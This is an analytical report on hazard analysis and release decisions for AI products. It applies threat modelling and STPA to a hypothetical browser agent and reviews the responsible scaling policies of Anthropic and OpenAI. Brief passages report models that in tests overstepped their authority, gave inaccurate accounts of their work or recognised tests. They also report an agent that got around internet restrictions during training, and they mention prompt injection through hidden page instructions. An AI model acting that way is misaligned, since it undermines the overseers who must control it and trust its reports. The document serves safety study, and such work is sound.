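| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so checklists may have helped a little, but they didn't come close to halving deaths. Deaths after inpatient procedures also fell only slightly (from 1.71% to 1.58%), so the many minor operations in Ontario don't explain the gap.

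The earlier result may be too optimistic. Neither study had a control group, and staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Ontario's hospitals may also have ticked boxes without doing the checks. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Leape, a Harvard public-health researcher, doubted claims of full compliance. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Most of the other studies that found large benefits tested the checklist together with team training, which Ontario didn't require.

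People who build AI systems have similar worries. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Participants thought a list could strengthen the position of employees who already raise concerns, but they feared that colleagues would complete it superficially. One warned that any item with a required number would be easy to game. In interviews for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven participants said that practitioners often have no incentive to discuss such questions critically.

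Even a team that takes its checklist seriously can use it only to catch known steps that somebody has skipped. A surgical team knows to confirm the patient's identity, and a list helps when everyone is in a hurry, but it can't remind people of a hazard that nobody has thought of. Madaio and colleagues suggest structural engineering as a better model for AI, because engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which are unknown in advance. The rest of this section is about how to run that discussion.

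### A browser assistant that passes the old checklist

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that operates a user's browser. It can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, and it has the user's logins for e-mail, a bank, several shops, a health portal and an employer's systems. The assistant passes every item on the checklist that the company originally wrote for its chatbot. The checklist covers whether the model refuses to help with weapons, malware, fraud and child abuse, whether it responds well to people in crisis, and whether the classifiers work in every supported language.

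Those items all concern what the model writes, but this product can also do harm through ordinary actions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, and the user agrees that the agent should move the meeting. The agent moves it and reveals the appointment in its e-mail to colleagues. Nobody attacked the system, and a classifier that looks for dangerous content would probably not flag the e-mail.

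To look for such hazards, the company first describes who will use the assistant and for what. The description should also cover people the assistant affects who never chose to use it, such as colleagues who receive its e-mails. The company should then list what the assistant can read, what it can change, and which changes nobody can undo. If the assistant is logged in to ten sites, information can pass from one site to another in 90 ways (10 × 9), and testing each site separately would cover none of them.

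Doshi and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise requirements for such a wide range of tasks. The company could narrow the range by launching the assistant for shopping first, without access to e-mail or health records.

### Threat modelling

In threat modelling, a method from computer security, analysts list what is worth protecting, who might want to attack it, how they could reach it and what stands in their way. In their comments on draft government guidance about AI misuse, the US nonprofits CDT and Data & Society similarly recommend asking who has access to the model, what those people want, and what resources and knowledge they have.

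| Actor | Aim | Route | Why the chatbot's safeguards may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who runs a website | Take the user's money or data | Hidden instructions in a page that the assistant reads | The user's own request is harmless, and a ban would punish the victim |
| Controlling partner | Read the user's messages | The user's unlocked computer | The requests seem to come from the account's owner |
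| Spammer | Send messages in bulk | The spammer's own e-mail and social media accounts | Each message may look ordinary |

A chatbot's safeguards are mostly designed for cases where the account holder is the attacker, but in two of these rows the account holder is the victim. The company would therefore have to protect users from web pages and from people close to them, which is a different job from screening users' requests.

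The last row resembles a hazard that Anthropic found before launching its own computer-use tool. The company determined that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so it added new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

### Finding unsafe actions without an attacker

Analysts who use only threat modelling could miss the leaked medical appointment, because threat modelling starts with an adversary. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can cover harm that nobody intends. Older methods of safety engineering trace how a broken part or a human error leads to an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that this approach proved inadequate as systems became more complex and came to include software. In such systems, an accident can result from the way the parts interact, even when each part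 works as designed.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps, which the company could apply to its browser assistant as follows.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is a violation of something that a person affected by the system values, such as their money or privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, one hazard is that the assistant doesn't know whether a payment has gone through.
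2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who controls what, and what feedback they receive. The user instructs the assistant and the assistant operates the bank's website. The assistant learns the result from the page, but the user may learn it only from the assistant's summary.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, analysts consider whether it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
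4. **Work out the loss scenarios.** Analysts look for reasons why a controller might take each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the situation.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the four ways an action can be unsafe. The next table applies them to two of the assistant's actions.

| How the action is unsafe | Paying a bill | Asking the user to confirm |
|---|---|---|
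| Not taken | The assistant reports that it has paid a bill when it hasn't | It sends private details to an employer without asking |
| Taken | It pays a forged invoice | It asks about every click, so the user stops reading the questions |
| Wrong time or order | It pays before the user's salary arrives | It asks after it has already submitted the form |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It moves money out of savings but never pays the bill | It treats approval of one purchase as approval of later ones |

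In one loss scenario, the bank's page times out just after the assistant submits a payment. The assistant takes the missing confirmation to mean that the payment failed, and pays again. The bank's website has processed both payments correctly, the user did ask for the bill to be paid, and a content classifier has nothing to flag. The remedy is to require the assistant to check the account's history before repeating a payment, and to ask the user if the history is unclear.

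Analysts can also turn a hazard into a constraint by stating the condition that the system must never enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The company could violate this constraint without changing its safeguards, for example by switching to a new model that can complete tasks the old one always abandoned.

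### From requirements to rules

A model may ignore a requirement that exists only as an instruction. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose rules that separate software enforces before each action, and sort them into four types. For the browser assistant, the software could:

- block text from the health portal from entering a work e-mail;
- require a check of the account's history before a repeated payment;
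- allow the assistant to read product pages without asking;
- ask the user to confirm the first payment to anyone new.

They limit confirmation to cases where a real loss is possible, since people get used to frequent warnings and approve them without thinking.

To test the idea, the researchers built a formal model of the tools and rules, then used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. These results are good evidence that the rules are logically consistent, but the researchers hadn't yet built software to enforce them in a working agent. A real browser would also need correct labels on its data, because if the software labels a medical page as public, it will let the text through.

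Writing the rules is another source of error. Dantas (2026) reports in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of the plain-language descriptions in one benchmark into a formal planning language. A person should therefore check that each rule matches what the team intended.

### Imagining failure and asking other people

Threat modelling and STPA both rely on the team's description of the system, so their results miss whatever that description leaves out. An imagined-failure exercise, or premortem, starts from a failure and looks for its causes. Participants assume that it is a year after launch and the company has had to withdraw the assistant. Each person writes down why, alone, before the group compares answers. Telling everyone to assume failure makes it easier for a junior employee to voice a doubt, and writing alone keeps the first speaker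 from influencing the other answers.

One person might write that thousands of assistants booked every free appointment at a clinic within seconds, leaving none for patients who phoned. Another might write that the assistant had renewed unwanted subscriptions for months. Neither story is evidence that such a failure is likely, so the team still has to check whether the product could behave that way.

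Engineers will mostly imagine the failures that engineers notice. CDT and Data & Society recommend consulting social scientists, advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse from the planning stage onwards. An adviser at a domestic-violence charity might see at once that a controlling partner could use an AI assistant to search years of messages in minutes. A bank's fraud investigator might ask who bears the loss when an assistant makes a payment with the customer's login. Anthropic works with outside experts on terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, and uses their concerns to write difficult test prompts.

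Consulting only users can miss the people most at risk. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks the police about a predictive policing system but not the communities the police will patrol. Even participants whose teams had involved affected communities were unsure how to use the feedback, because paying customers usually have much more influence. The company could reduce this problem by requiring whoever approves the launch to answer each serious concern in writing.

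### Frameworks that sort questions by harm

A harm framework gives these discussions some structure. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) divides possible harms into five types. The questions in the table apply these types to the browser assistant.

| Type of harm | A question about the browser assistant |
|---|---|
| Physical | Could it order the wrong medicine or cancel a hospital appointment? |
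| Psychological | Could someone use it to monitor or harass a partner? |
| Economic | Could it pay twice or buy something non-refundable by mistake? |
| Societal | Could thousands of assistants flood a public consultation with comments? |
| Individual autonomy | Could it accept terms on a person's behalf without their knowledge? |

For each type of harm, Anthropic considers factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, how much the technology contributes to it and how feasible it is to reduce. When the company applied the framework to computer use, it looked at banking software, where automation could enable fraud, and at communication tools, which people could use for phishing or influence operations. The analysis led the company to tighten its enforcement thresholds and start reviewing summaries of activity.

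Such a framework makes a team less likely to spend the whole meeting on fraud and forget about health. But a team that knows nothing about hospitals could still write "none" next to physical harm. Anthropic's account also doesn't include the number of hazards that its staff found only because of the framework.

### Two metrics for after launch

The company can't remove every hazard, so it should decide before launch how it would notice if one occurred. Two of the hazards above are fairly easy to turn into metrics.

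| Hazard | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals private information | Share of transfers between logged-in sites that disclose something the user didn't intend | Reviewers have to see private data and may misjudge what the user wanted |
| The assistant pays twice | Share of payments that repeat an earlier amount and recipient within 24 hours and that the user didn't intend | Misses duplicates made through a different site or in a different amount |

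Suppose the assistant carries out a million tasks a day and moves information between logged-in sites in 50,000 of them. Reviewers check a random 2,000 of these transfers, with the users' permission, and find six unwanted disclosures. This gives an estimate of 150 disclosures a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 330. A random sample of 2,000 from all tasks would contain only about 0.3 disclosures on average, so the reviewers would probably have found none. By identifying which tasks to sample, the hazard analysis greatly reduces the number that reviewers need to check.

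Duplicate payments are easier to count because the company can search the assistant's logs for them. If the assistant makes 20,000 payments a day and 40 are repeats, the company can ask those 40 users whether they wanted to pay twice. If 30 say no, 0.15% of payments are mistaken duplicates.

The company should judge the assistant by the share of tasks it completes both safely and correctly, alongside the two hazard metrics, rather than by how many unsafe actions its rules block. In a study Dantas describes of agents that carry out transactions, safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks without a safety violation or a mistake, because they found other unsafe routes. The share of tasks completed safely and correctly would also fall if the company cut disclosures by making the assistant give up on most tasks.

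### Does structured analysis find more hazards?

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a scenario from an existing safety argument and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Rismani and colleagues used STPA on a system that predicts infections in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. They report that it helped them detect hazards that build up from separate small problems and trace each harm to someone who could reduce it.

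These results make it plausible that STPA adds something, but neither study shows that it works better than another method given the same time. Mylius started from an argument that other researchers had already written, and a careful second look with any method might have found gaps in it. A fairer test would give separate teams the same product and different methods. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) and *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared STPA with older techniques, but for conventional software-based systems. For an AI product, researchers would also need to check which predicted hazards occurred after launch, because the method that produces the longest list could just be producing the most false alarms.

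Finding hazards this way is slow. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met with two machine-learning researchers every month for eight months. The study of image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. An AI company could release several new models in eight months. It could save time by analyzing irreversible actions first, such as payments and sent messages, and leaving product searches until later.

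A language model could also carry out part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses one to carry out STPA, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards found include an unlogged model call and a report e-mailed while errors remain unresolved. If the company used the same model for the assistant and the analysis, the analysis might miss hazards for the same reasons that the assistant creates them.

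The results also depend on who takes part, and the analysis has no natural end. If the assistant has 20 actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways on ten sites, the team has 800 combinations to consider before it looks for causes. The team could stop when further sessions produce no new serious hazards, but this may only mean that the same people have run out of ideas.

Having two teams list hazards separately gives a rough check on how many have been missed. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards, the other lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 42, but the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of about 60 (30 × 24 / 12). The true total is probably higher, since both teams will notice the obvious hazards. The estimate still gives the company a reason to bring in a third group with different experience instead of meeting with the first two again.

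### Adding the findings to the checklist

Once a team understands a hazard, a checklist becomes useful again. After the duplicate payment, the team can add the question "Does the agent check whether an action succeeded before it tries again?" to the checklist for every later product that handles money. It can turn the leaked appointment into a test case in which a fictional user has a health portal and work e-mail open. Anthropic similarly uses what it learns from outside experts to change its policies, training and detection systems.

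The company can't keep adding items to the list indefinitely. Madaio and colleagues review research showing that airline pilots skipped or combined items they thought other checks covered, and missed critical actions as a result. Madaio, Chen and colleagues also warn in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that a general list can lose its relevance to a particular product. The company could keep a short common list, let each team add items for its own product, and remove items that no longer apply. The list should also include at least one open-ended question, such as "What can this product do that our last one couldn't?" For the browser assistant, the answer would have been that it can spend the user's money and send messages in the user's name, neither of which the chatbot's checklist covered.

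## How are benefits weighed against risks before release?

The company with the browser assistant can prevent duplicate payments, but some other hazards will remain at launch, and someone has to decide whether the product's benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires Anthropic to explain whether benefits justify risks but doesn't provide a method for estimating the benefits.

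A company deciding whether to release an AI assistant should count only the benefit it adds to what people can already use. If the assistant saves a user 30 minutes a week over working by hand, but a rival's assistant already saves 25, releasing it saves that user only 5 more minutes. The company has to use the same baseline for risk. If it measures benefits against a world without AI but risks against a world full of rivals' AI, almost any release will seem justified.

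Who gains and who loses also matters. A blind user who can't operate her bank's website may gain far more from an assistant than five minutes a week. Patients who can't get an appointment because assistants have booked every slot gain nothing. Some losses can be reversed, such as a duplicate payment that a bank refunds, but a diagnosis disclosed to colleagues can't be taken back. Uncertainty is easier to accept when the company can correct its mistakes after launch.

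Delaying a release deprives users of its benefits in the meantime. The delay improves safety only if the company uses the time to learn or fix something.

### The comparison with medicines

Medicines regulators have long weighed benefits against risks before approving a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses four headings: the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risk along with ways to manage it. Under each heading, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects that would rule out a headache pill, because untreated cancer is far worse than a headache.

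Regulators can also approve a dangerous drug with restrictions. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, yet the FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that controlled who could prescribe and dispense it.

AI developers could copy drug regulators' written reasoning and restricted access, but estimating benefits and risks is harder for a general-purpose model. Regulators approve a drug for a named condition, so a trial can count how many patients improve, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Attackers also change their methods to get more harm out of a model, which patients in a trial don't do with a drug. And people who take a drug usually receive both its benefits and its side effects, and can agree to that trade-off, while misuse of a model can harm others who never agreed to the risk, such as a hospital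 hit by ransomware.

Models also change too fast for long trials. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so the results of a five-year study still apply to the drug when the study ends. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to help determine how much its models add to biological risk, but called the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

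Finally, a drug company can't approve its own drug, while AI developers mostly make their own release decisions.

### Who should get a model that finds software flaws?

OpenAI had to weigh the benefits of releasing GPT-6 Astra against the risks. It placed the model at its "critical" level for cybersecurity in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model could find new software flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without human help if it had the right tools and access.

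The developer could offer this ability to everyone, to vetted defenders or to no one.

| | Everyone | Vetted defenders | No one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Any organisation can check its software, however small | Maintainers of important software find and fix flaws first | None from this model |
| Harm | Attackers find flaws faster than many organisations can install fixes | Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders, agents that exceed their instructions | Defenders are unprepared if a rival releases the same ability |
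| Evidence | Tests of the model; records of past attacks | The same, plus logs from known customers | Almost none about real use |
| Main uncertainty | How many attackers would use it | How well the vetting works | When rivals will catch up |

To compare the options, the developer needs at least rough numbers. These are invented, and count serious attacks per year.

| Option | Attacks prevented | Attacks added | Net change |
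|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 20 more |
| Vetted defenders | 30 | 5 | 25 fewer |
| No one | 0 | 0 | none |

Vetted access is best here, and the developer can choose it even if quite unsure of the figures. General access would do better only if it added fewer than 15 attacks, instead of 60.

The choice is less clear if attackers already have a similar tool. Suppose they can use a poorly protected rival model, so general access would add only 10 attacks and vetted access only 1. The net reductions would then be 30 and 29 attacks, and the developer could reasonably choose either. If defenders could use the rival model too, the benefits of release would also shrink.

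The total number of attacks doesn't show who is harmed. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the vetted defenders, and if it takes months to update its software, it could be worse off under vetted access even if the total falls.

Vetting customers doesn't prevent harm that comes from the model itself. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. An honest defender who runs such a model as an agent could therefore attack a stranger's systems without intending to.

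The developer might delay vetted access until it has improved the vetting. Suppose this would take three months and cut the added attacks from 5 to 2 a year. Waiting would give up a net reduction of about 6 attacks (a quarter of the yearly 25), and the better vetting would take about two years to make up for that. If the developer expects to replace the model within months, the delay isn't worth it on these figures. It could still be worth it if the weakness might let someone attack a power grid, because the table gives every attack the same weight.

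### Starting small and being ready to stop

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first and expands it if the results are good. It might start with 50 maintainers of important software and then add 500 security teams. In 2024, Anthropic published a plan to vet partners who need adjusted safeguards, based on how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy at the time required systems open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming, but relied on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

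A first stage without incidents is only weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. If none of the 50 maintainers misuses the model, the misuse rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, which would mean 30 of the next 500 organisations. The developer probably also chose the 50 it trusted most, and it can count only the misuse it detects.

The developer should set its conditions for withdrawal before the first stage, when it has no customers to disappoint. For this model, it might decide that:

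- if a vetted account takes part in a real attack, staff close it and recheck every account that passed the same vetting;
- if an agent enters a system outside its instructions, staff switch off unsupervised use for everyone until they find the cause;
- if maintainers fix fewer than half of the reported flaws within 90 days, the developer stops adding organisations, because a long list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing.

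The last condition is that the expected benefit has appeared. Withdrawing access can't undo the discovery of a flaw. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't withdraw the model at all.

### Fixed thresholds and Anthropic's change of policy

Outsiders can check whether a company kept to fixed thresholds like these, and managers can't easily relax them just before a launch. Alternatively, decision-makers can weigh all the evidence at the time and argue for a conclusion, which lets them handle cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic has moved from the first approach towards the second.

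Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't. An escape clause allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's website, that from the second version onwards Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

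Specific rules make breaches visible. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them after breaking them.

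Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the assessment is adequate.

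Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their protections.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: governments had acted slowly on safety, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high.

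Unclear test results are a weak reason to give up thresholds, because a company can decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a crossing. Anthropic says it took this approach, adding the relevant safeguards when it was unsure. Williams and Freund describe a related but harder problem, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a pause. A fixed threshold can therefore move commercial pressure from the release decision to the measurement.

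The argument about competitors depends on how they would respond to a pause. Suppose Anthropic's models add one unit of risk and two rivals' models add two units each. If Anthropic pauses and the rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls from five to four. The pause increases total risk only if the rivals' risk rises by more than one unit as they take the lead and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thinks a pause could make the world less safe. That could be true, but Anthropic also profits from continuing.

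thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. No test result automatically blocks a release. He also worries that Anthropic may lose the practical ability to pause if it no longer has to plan for one. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic will largely be grading its own homework, and they fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

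The new policy still had ambiguous thresholds. Version 3.0 defines one threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since version 3.0.

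### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey couldn't support the claim.

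The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

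Five employees gave higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR warned that such conversations could push people towards lower answers, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Anthropic also followed up only on the higher answers, so it would have missed anyone who chose the lowest answer by mistake.

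METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. In a March review of a separate report on sabotage, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called several of the supporting claims weak. In both reviews, part of METR's confidence came from the model's record since its public release, which Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model.

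### OpenAI's safety cases and the model it held back

OpenAI has also begun to ask for written safety arguments. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The paper described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

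The September guidelines combine written arguments with fixed thresholds. For example, developers would track how often a model recognises tests and set levels that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only this stage of training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a given context, so an argument about training in isolation wouldn't justify a public release.

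On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain also described safety as involving a trade-off. According to Mint, making the model more persistent on difficult tasks conflicted with keeping it within its authority.

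The decision shows that a company can give up a planned launch over safety. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under ordinary circumstances, because its models had recently broken into outside systems and another such incident would have been very damaging. Jain's quoted remarks include no score or pass mark. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as critical for cybersecurity, so outsiders need the criteria to judge why that model passed and this one failed.

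OpenAI has since suggested shared thresholds for all AI developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing development. Shared rules would weaken the argument that a careful company just falls behind its competitors, but the proposal does not specify the exact thresholds.

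### Keeping judgement honest

Outsiders can find mistakes more easily when a company writes down its reasons for releasing a model. METR found a miscounted survey answer by comparing Anthropic's published claim with details the company had given it, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. This is good evidence that outside review improves the documents, but not that it improves release decisions, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions.

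The survey also shows why companies should record dissent. Anthropic disclosed that five people had first given higher answers, but publishing all the answers before and after the follow-up would have been more informative. Under version 3.0, internal reviewers' criticisms go to the two executives who decide, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but that channel is less useful to someone who thinks a launch is unwise but permitted by the policy. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish how often objections change a decision.

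Outside reviewers need independence and time. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, although it removed nothing. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it in May, and the review didn't cover Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a broader model for outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot.

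Companies can also check their judgement by scoring their predictions. Suppose the people who approve launches give each one a 5% chance of a serious misuse incident within six months, and 4 of 20 launches have one. If 5% were right and the launches were independent, a result at least this bad would occur only 1.6% of the time, so the approvers probably underestimated the risk. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on safety goals, but finishing a project on time doesn't test the company's risk estimates. METR's earlier trials with software developers led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

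Scoring approvers' predictions works poorly for rare catastrophes. If approvers estimate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per launch and the true chance is 1%, there is still an 82% chance that 20 launches will pass without one. Companies should therefore also score predictions about more frequent events, such as new jailbreaks or agents exceeding their authority.

These assessments matter only if someone can stop a launch. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a launch. But stopping can be slow. When an agent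 got around its internet restrictions during training in September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after monitors alerted OpenAI.

A company that can't name a score that would block a launch can still commit to a release procedure in advance. It could require an outside review, written objections and a recorded prediction from each approver before every major release. Outsiders could then check that all three existed. This would take time. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of one report, while thezvi estimates that Anthropic releases a new model about every two months.
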